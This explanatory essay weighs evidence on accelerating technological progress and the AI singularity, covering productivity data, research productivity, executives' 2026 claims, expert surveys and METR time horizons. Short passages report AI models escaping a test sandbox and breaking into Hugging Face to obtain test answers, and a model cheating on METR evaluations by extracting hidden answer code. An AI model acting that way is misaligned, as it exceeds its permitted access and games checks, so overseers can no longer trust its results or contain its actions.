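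Gordon's explanation is that many of these changes could happen only once, such as replacing wells with piped water or ending the washing of clothes by hand. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner, but airliners have flown no faster since 1958. He considers inventions since 1970 just as ingenious, but says they have mostly affected entertainment, communication and information. People still eat, dress, travel and heat their homes much as their grandparents did.

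The historical part of this argument is strong because it covers the breadth of technological change as well as its speed, which a chart of computing power cannot do. His forecast is weaker, because a list of past inventions doesn't show what people will invent next. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at the same university, replied that even if the easy ideas have gone, better instruments and computers let scientists make discoveries they couldn't make before.

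Gordon expected output per hour to grow by only about 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040. American growth since 2019 has been well above that, at 2.2% a year. The 2.2% figure is for business, and Gordon's forecast was for the whole economy, where productivity usually grows somewhat more slowly, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of a full percentage point.

### Do the official figures miss the acceleration?

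Believers reasonably object that these statistics were designed for goods like steel and wheat. Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly values things at the price people pay, so a free map or encyclopedia adds almost nothing beyond the advertising it carries. If an online encyclopedia replaces a printed one, measured output may even fall.

These free goods are worth a great deal to their users. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues asked Americans how much money they would need to go without various services, and held some of them to their choice. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year. However, people would also want a very large sum to give up running water, and most of its value never appeared in GDP either. Acceleration depends on how much the value missing from GDP grows each year. In a related study, Brynjolfsson's group estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook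 would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points to annual American growth. Making up for the slowdown since the special century would take dozens of products on that scale, with none of them replacing another.

The economist Chad Syverson tested whether uncounted gains from information technology could explain the productivity slowdown that began around 2004. He calculated that American output in 2015 would have been close to $3 trillion higher without the slowdown, which is much more than estimates of the uncounted value of internet services. Productivity also slowed in many other rich countries, by amounts unrelated to how much information technology they made or used. If uncounted gains were the explanation, the measured slowdown should have been largest where people used the technology most.

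Changes in quality cause a similar problem. When a new phone costs as much as the old one but takes better pictures, statisticians have to estimate how much of the price pays for the improvement. In a study of lighting, the Yale economist William Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes missed most of the fall in the cost of light from candles to electric lamps, because they tracked the price of lamps and fuel instead of the light people got from them.

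Most of the error in the lighting example occurred before 1970. Statisticians also missed much of the value of penicillin, refrigerators and indoor plumbing, so correcting the whole record would raise growth in Gordon's special century as well. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated that official figures missed about half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013 because they handled new products badly. They found no sharp increase in the error that would explain the later slowdown, and an error of constant size makes growth look too low in every period without hiding an acceleration.

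The other main defence is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Power stations opened in the 1880s, but American factories didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after they had replaced central steam engines and shafts with separate electric motors and rearranged their floors to suit. Brynjolfsson, Syverson and Daniel Rock call this pattern the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. For example, a firm with 100 employees might assign ten of them to retrain staff and redesign its work around new software. Its measured output would drop by a tenth because this investment isn't counted. When all 100 returned to ordinary work, output might rise to 20% above its original level, partly because of that earlier investment.

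They estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would have made American TFP 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017. That is a large correction to the level, but if it built up evenly over 25 years, it would add only about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth. A constant delay also only postpones an acceleration. If technology had been speeding up since 1950 and each invention took thirty years to pay off, productivity would have been speeding up since 1980. The J-curve is therefore a good reason not to judge AI by today's statistics, but it cannot reconcile those statistics with a century of accelerating progress.

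Brynjolfsson and Gordon have a bet on productivity growth in American business. Brynjolfsson wins $400 if it averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. He is ahead so far, and growth would have to fall to about 1% a year for the rest of the decade for Gordon to win. Even if Brynjolfsson wins clearly, growth could still be slower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

### More researchers for the same progress

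Charts of improving technology rarely show how much research the improvement took. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divide a technology's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it, and call the result research productivity. The effective number is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so it includes money spent on equipment. If raising crop yields by 2% a year once took ten researchers and now takes twenty, research productivity has halved.

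The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The density of chips kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by almost 7% a year. The paper also found that research productivity had declined for crop yields, new drugs, medical treatment and individual firms. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so research productivity was down by a factor of 41. At that pace, research productivity halves about every 13 years, and the country has to double its research effort in the same time to keep growth constant.

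Chip research shows the opposite of self-feeding acceleration. Between 1971 and 2014 chip engineers got the improving tools that Kurzweil's theory relies on, yet they needed 18 times the effort to keep density growing at the same rate. The trend stayed exponential because the industry increased its research effort exponentially. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, and ideas had become harder to find at the same rate per doubling of density, growth would have slowed from about 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Kurzweil expected rising spending to make growth faster than exponential, but in chips it only kept growth steady.

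Research effort cannot expand indefinitely unless machines can do the research, because a workforce that grows by 1% a year cannot forever supply a research staff that grows by 7%.

Some economists dispute that percentage growth is the right standard. An essay published by the OECD cites American corn, whose yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Because yields were rising, the same annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0% in percentage terms. Bloom and colleagues would call this a fall in research productivity, but one could equally say that constant effort kept producing constant gains. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* likewise questions the use of percentages as the benchmark. The objection is fair when judging research policy, but it doesn't support the case for accelerating change, because constant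 gains from constant effort are linear progress.

Newer studies question whether a shortage of ideas is slowing growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms now get more patents, on average, for each unit of research. It also found that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady for four decades, while the part of growth that patents do not explain has declined. If a patent represents about as much of an idea as it used to, researchers are as inventive as ever and something else is slowing firms' growth. That assumption is hard to verify, because firms can split one invention into several patents.

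*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that the returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It concludes that new ideas also make rivals' technology obsolete sooner. A firm can therefore earn a good return on research while the economy gains less, because part of the firm's gain is a competitor's loss. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk magazine, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

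These replies mostly offer different explanations for the same outcome. Whether ideas are scarce, short-lived or poorly used, the United States spends far more on research than it did in 1970, but its productivity is growing no faster. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on a forum about progress, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that the second effect has usually been stronger over the long run. This view fits the centuries of acceleration before 1970 but not the decades since.

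### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to estimate whether 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents had replaced earlier work or built on it. A paper or patent scores close to 1 if later work cites it without citing the work it drew on, because it has probably replaced that work. It scores close to −1 if later work cites both, because it has built on that work. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80–90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

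The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same from year to year, while the total number of papers grew enormously. So although the averages seemed to confirm that science was slowing down, it may have produced as many breakthroughs as before, along with much more routine work. Even in that case, breakthroughs did not become more frequent, despite far more people looking for them.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues found a more basic problem with missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, later work cannot appear to cite them, so the paper gets the maximum disruptiveness score of 1 if anyone cites it. Missing references are much more common in older records. Suppose 10% of early papers lack references and the rest score zero on average, which makes the overall average 0.1. If better records reduce that share to 1%, the average drops to 0.01, and disruptiveness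 seems to have fallen by 90% although science has not changed. Holst's group reported that most of the decline disappeared when they removed papers with no recorded references.

Park, Leahey and Funk answered that a decline remains after they exclude or adjust for these papers. Other researchers have pointed out that reference lists have grown longer. This makes later work more likely to cite a paper's sources, which automatically lowers scores. The decline is no longer credible at the size first reported. A smaller decline is possible, but the measure is too sensitive to citation habits to show whether discovery has slowed. It also provides no evidence that discovery has sped up.

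### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Even if progress has not accelerated so far, the economy might show early signs of a coming acceleration. Nordhaus (2021) looked for these signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and asked what would happen if information technology kept improving rapidly and gradually took over production. In the working paper, Nordhaus (2015) wrote that the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour and materials. If it substitutes well, companies keep replacing other inputs with cheap computing, and growth keeps rising. Otherwise, the inputs that improve slowly become the bottleneck and absorb most of the spending.

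Each test looks for a trend that should appear if substitution is easy.

| What should happen before a singularity | Did the data show it? |
|---|---|
| Consumers shift their spending towards information goods | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Yes, slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output | No |
| The prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No |
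| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly |
| Wages grow faster and faster | No |

A commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted five failures and two passes in the results, with the two passes pointing to a singularity more than 100 years away. The opening post summarised the conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

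Two of the tests now look somewhat better for believers. Productivity growth in the United States has risen since Nordhaus wrote, though not beyond its post-war average. Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune. The other 47% includes profits and rent as well as the return on machines, and it is still less than halfway to 100%. The labour share can also fall for reasons unrelated to computing, such as weaker unions or less competition between companies.

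Nordhaus's tests are best at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity. He extended trends from a period when computers helped people with their work but could seldom replace them. AI that could do most jobs would change how easily computing substitutes for labour. His results are therefore good evidence that the economy was not already approaching a singularity in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about what would follow if such AI arrived.

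## Why do AI leaders now say the singularity is near or has begun?

Several leaders of AI companies now think AI that can do most jobs is close, and in 2026 some of them said the singularity had already begun. Most did not define the word, but judging by their other remarks, they usually meant that AI was improving very fast or had started to help build better AI. Evidence supports both claims, but neither amounts to an intelligence explosion, and no speaker showed that technology as a whole was speeding up.

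### From "Situational Awareness" to "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays about 165 pages long. He estimated that the computing power used to train the largest AI models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making that computing power about three times as effective each year. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student, and argued that another jump of that size would probably bring AGI by 2027. He wrote that hundreds of millions of copies of the AGI could then do ten years' worth of research on algorithms in a year or less.

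Aschenbrenner's forecast adds a date to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He had figures for computing power, but he got from those to AGI through the comparison with schoolchildren, which is not a measurement. He also founded a fund that invests in AI, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his view.

A year later, in "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He was more careful in the rest of the essay, where he called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system autonomously updating its own code. As evidence he cited scientists who said AI had made them two or three times more productive. He also argued that profits from AI were paying for more data centres, and that robots able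 to build other robots were not far off.

Altman expected people in the 2030s to love their families and swim in lakes as before, and wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve. But no point on an exponential curve marks the start of a singularity, so the claim that it has begun is hard to test. He also forecast specific advances for 2026 and 2027, so he was not using "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction is impossible. He defends the modest version of accelerating change and adds that AI has begun to help advance AI research.

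The newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" and read the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. His financial interest is clearer in his February 2025 post "Three Observations". Altman wrote that a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so each equal gain requires several times more resources than the last. In 2005, Vinge had worried about much the same relation between hardware and software. Altman still saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop", because he thought the value of steadily increasing intelligence grows superexponentially. The case for investing in OpenAI depends on that claim, but he gave no figures to support it.

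### The statements of 2026

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest meaning of "singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI has in effect reached AGI | None; AGI could come first |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | We are in the "foothills of the singularity" | A future event that agents foreshadow |
| 22 July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | Not stated |
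| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Not stated; gradual change in his 2025 essay |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Recursive self-improvement is starting | Early stage of an intelligence explosion |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | Science moving too fast to follow |

Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that the first four speakers used similar words for different positions. Huang's claim on Lex Fridman's podcast was about AGI. He later dismissed talk of a singularity and conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The two statements are compatible, since a person can think machines already match people without expecting them to improve uncontrollably. Both also suit a company that sells AI chips, because customers want powerful AI and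 governments want safe AI, so his commercial interest doesn't tell us what he believes.

After Google's annual developer conference, Hassabis described current AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, as a dress rehearsal. The metaphor puts the singularity in the future but doesn't indicate how far away it is. Google sells such agents, so he too benefits when people see them as the start of something larger.

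*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. His reply gave no definition or evidence. He had said much the same in January, so his reply is weak evidence that anything changed in July. Musk owns an AI company and has warned about the dangers of AI for years.

Altman made his remark on the podcast *Relentless*. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had waited for this moment all his life and that it would be "hugely positive". He also called the visions of some other companies "quite terrifying".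 Optimism about the singularity was useful to OpenAI, which had just admitted a serious security failure.

Altman's remark was bolder than his essay from the year before because it dropped the essay's distinction between AI that helps researchers and AI that improves itself. He didn't point to any new capability that would explain the change. He may have been speaking loosely on a podcast.

Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and Anthropic has supported this claim with its own figures on how much of its research Claude, its AI model, now does. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. He committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised to do the same.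 A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's sales, so the essay is harder to dismiss as advertising, although strict rules can also protect leading companies from smaller rivals.

### Has it begun by any definition?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained in July that none of the chief executives had said what they meant by the singularity, so he tried several definitions himself in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. If the singularity means technology has grown beyond human control, he argued, it has not happened, because people can still switch AI off. If it means people have merged with machines, as Kurzweil expects, that hasn't happened either.

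To check whether Good's ultraintelligent machine existed yet, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet about AGI he had made 18 months earlier. By his count, AI could do at most two of them. The autumn's results in mathematics came later, but Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so success in one field is not enough to meet it. Marcus expects no singularity this decade and doubts that later generations will single out one moment as its start. He considered Hassabis's "foothills" the safer claim.

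Marcus also cites companies that boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hire people again. This is fair evidence against the view that AI can already do most jobs. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few AI laboratories while the rest of the economy changes slowly.

Business Insider asked five researchers and writers about Altman's remark, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that neither he nor Altman really believed AI had reached the threshold. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This objection is strong if "singularity" means that AI improves itself without people, but it doesn't refute the gradual process Altman described in 2025, which has no threshold.

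Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, answered that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Ajay Agrawal, an economist in Toronto, said AI systems "do not want anything" and that their goals come from people. Agrawal's point counts against stories of machines rebelling, but Good's argument doesn't require a machine to have desires. People could start the same loop by telling a system to design a better one.

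Nick Bostrom, like Kurzweil before him, compared the singularity to a black hole, but his point was that a traveller crosses the event horizon without noticing. The comparison is weakened by the fact that physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies, while nobody can do this for technology. Bostrom gave a more useful criterion when he said current systems show only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because they cannot keep learning. The Week quotes him describing AI as a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

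Only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman. Barrat thought the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers over several days, so the loss of control was real, though temporary. But Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. A computer worm can also escape its author's control, but that isn't considered a singularity.

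Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue that people and machines are not climbing "a single ladder", since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that a child can do. If they are right, there may never be a particular date when machines "surpass human intelligence". AI could still change science dramatically by being superhuman at the tasks that research depends on.

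### Clark's definition

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered Marcus's objection in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defines the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people struggle to keep up. He took the idea from Vinge and said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

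Clark argued that AI will reverse the long decline in research productivity. He said AI had proposed solutions to famous open problems in mathematics and often supplied the core insight. Biologists had used it to design viruses from scratch and find candidates for new drugs. AI could also operate laboratory equipment remotely. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

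These examples show that AI can contribute to difficult research, but not that science as a whole has sped up, which Clark's definition requires. Checking a mathematical proof doesn't take a laboratory, but a new drug still has to go through years of trials, and a company that writes ten times as much code doesn't necessarily make ten times as much progress. Clark spoke of the "first signs" that AI may be able to do frontier science, and he expected the general acceleration "in the coming years". His evidence supports that forecast better than it supports the claim that the singularity is here.

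### Are they sincere?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a month after Clark's lecture, and rose 17% above their initial price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists three explanations for the industry's dramatic warnings: the experts could be badly wrong, they could be exaggerating to attract money and attention, or they could be right.

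The second explanation doesn't fit everyone. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he denied that this was a marketing stunt and said many executives soften their language in public. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, so speaking out probably cost him money. His testimony is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincere people can share a mistake, especially when they work in the same few companies.

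Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI's risks at Cambridge, has pointed out that researchers who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them, according to Fortune (2025). A near-consensus inside these companies may therefore partly reflect who chose to work there. But insiders see new models months before anyone else does, which is a good reason to listen to them.

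### What do surveys of experts say?

Surveys reach beyond the leading companies, but most ask about AGI or human-level AI, not the singularity.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI venues | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published March 2025 | 475 people, two-thirds of them academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
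| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A standing panel of experts | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 (median) |

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AAAI question was about one method, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI soon.

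AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. Roughly half of the respondents gave it about even odds or better of being right. This suggests that experts take the argument seriously, but they are far less certain than some chief executives.

Survey respondents may not represent AI researchers in general. Only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those with strong views about AI's future may have been more willing to answer. Many people who publish AI papers work on narrow problems and have no special knowledge of the most advanced models. The answers also go out of date. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. All of these surveys predate the mathematical results that impressed Clark.

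Forecasters have also underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament, people with proven forecasting records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These errors are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the surveys suggest, though we can't infer how much earlier from success at a mathematics competition.

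### The vocabulary reaches governments

More than 1,100 researchers, most of them at large AI companies, asked governments in July to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research outpaced institutions. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Vinge made a similar argument about competition in 1993, but he concluded that the singularity was inevitable, while the signatories wanted governments to be ready to coordinate.

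Governments have adopted "superintelligence" more readily than "singularity". On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, and nobody can enforce it in court.

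Although these documents made a term from Bostrom's book part of official language within a week, they are poor evidence that officials expect superintelligence soon. Governments often borrow the vocabulary of the industries they deal with, and Trump promised at the same time never to "stifle" AI. The documents also ask only for voluntary audits, and a government that expected machines to surpass people within a few years would probably ask for more.

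### What should a sceptic concede?

The claims became bolder in November. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecasts five months earlier. According to The Business Times, it now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the change was in the right direction, but he worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

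On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and again welcomed everyone to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun's example shows that AI is not better than people at everything, but it is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because designing AI doesn't require driving a car.

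Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, went further, arguing from the proof that AI should soon be able to automate AI research because such research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI still needs "domain-specific knowledge, context, know-how". These may be hardest to supply, since much of a laboratory's practical knowledge is not written down. Wang rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable, calling it lazy thinking within the industry.

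In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective", which holds that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams doubts this, partly because changes of that size are rare and predictions of them need unusually strong evidence. But he thinks a responsible sceptic should accept that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do anything a human mind does.

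He also thinks sceptics should admit that none of their arguments is decisive. He says they show, at most, that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that self-improvement will be slower and superintelligence more uneven than believers expect. He points out that believers have often forecast AI's abilities better than their critics. This is true of some, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whose 2021 scenario for the next five years held up well. Others did worse. Marcus notes that Musk promised AGI by 2025.

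Disagreement about the singularity, however, is mostly about speed. Someone can agree with Williams that AI will gradually take over research and still expect change slow enough for people to follow, which would not be a singularity in Vinge's or Good's sense. Williams's concession matters more for policy. A government that sees only a one-in-ten chance of rapid self-improvement still has good reason to prepare for it, because there may be little time to do so once it starts.

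## Is AI progress exponential or faster?

The length of software task that AI models can complete, the best-known measure of AI progress, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. Researchers disagree about whether the pace is still rising. The newest models' results don't settle the question, because these models already succeed at most of the tasks in the test.

### How METR measures a time horizon

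METR reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task six times, and software scores the attempts. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

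The chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first tested it in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. These two figures make β about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

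A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system works on it, and systems usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

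### The readings so far

METR (2026) recalculated its figures in January with a larger set of 228 tasks, which gave the first five readings in the table.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
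| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the readings for recent models by up to a fifth, but the overall rise is far larger than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) describes a forecast from January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, Opus 4.6 had already reached half that.

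The doubling time depends on the year the count starts. The last column below extends each trend from Opus 4.5 to November 2026, a year after its release.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated a doubling time of about four months, which would give a forecast of 43 hours. All of these forecasts exceed 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can't reliably show which trend was right.

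The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or tenfold growth a year, compared with 17-fold with the new set. The new tasks lowered the results for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the growth between them faster. METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others.

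Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans affect the time horizons more than the trend. If all these figures were double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people, because those tasks would then seem shorter than they are for an average professional. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

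Cheating also makes models' abilities harder to measure. METR (2026) found in June that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to exploit the test. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### What the November update added

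METR published a broader set of tests on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement.

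In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving at such work. METR rated the newest models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades are too little data to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain hard to establish.

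This gap limits what the main trend can show. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, where a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR also scores its original tasks automatically, so they cover the kind of work this training should improve most.

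### One speed-up or continuing acceleration?

METR's doubling times are shorter when measured from later starting years. Continuing acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would a single switch from a slower exponential to a faster one. Researchers found the same ambiguity in a century of computing data. METR prefers an exponential because it fitted the data on AI models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. But that comparison ended before most of the fast progress in the table above, and METR does not report testing a switch between two exponentials.

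A year of measurements is too little to distinguish exponential growth from faster growth. If the horizon first doubled in 120 days and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, then after almost 14 months the horizon would be only about 50% longer than if every doubling took 120 days. The uncertainty in a single measurement can be larger than that difference. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5, for example, runs from about half its estimated horizon to more than twice it.

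The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, adjusting for each test's difficulty. The best score rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since, a speed-up of about 90%. The pace since then has stayed between 14 and 16 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's Astra a score of 166 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, also about 15 points a year. The index therefore supports one speed-up followed by steady growth among public models.

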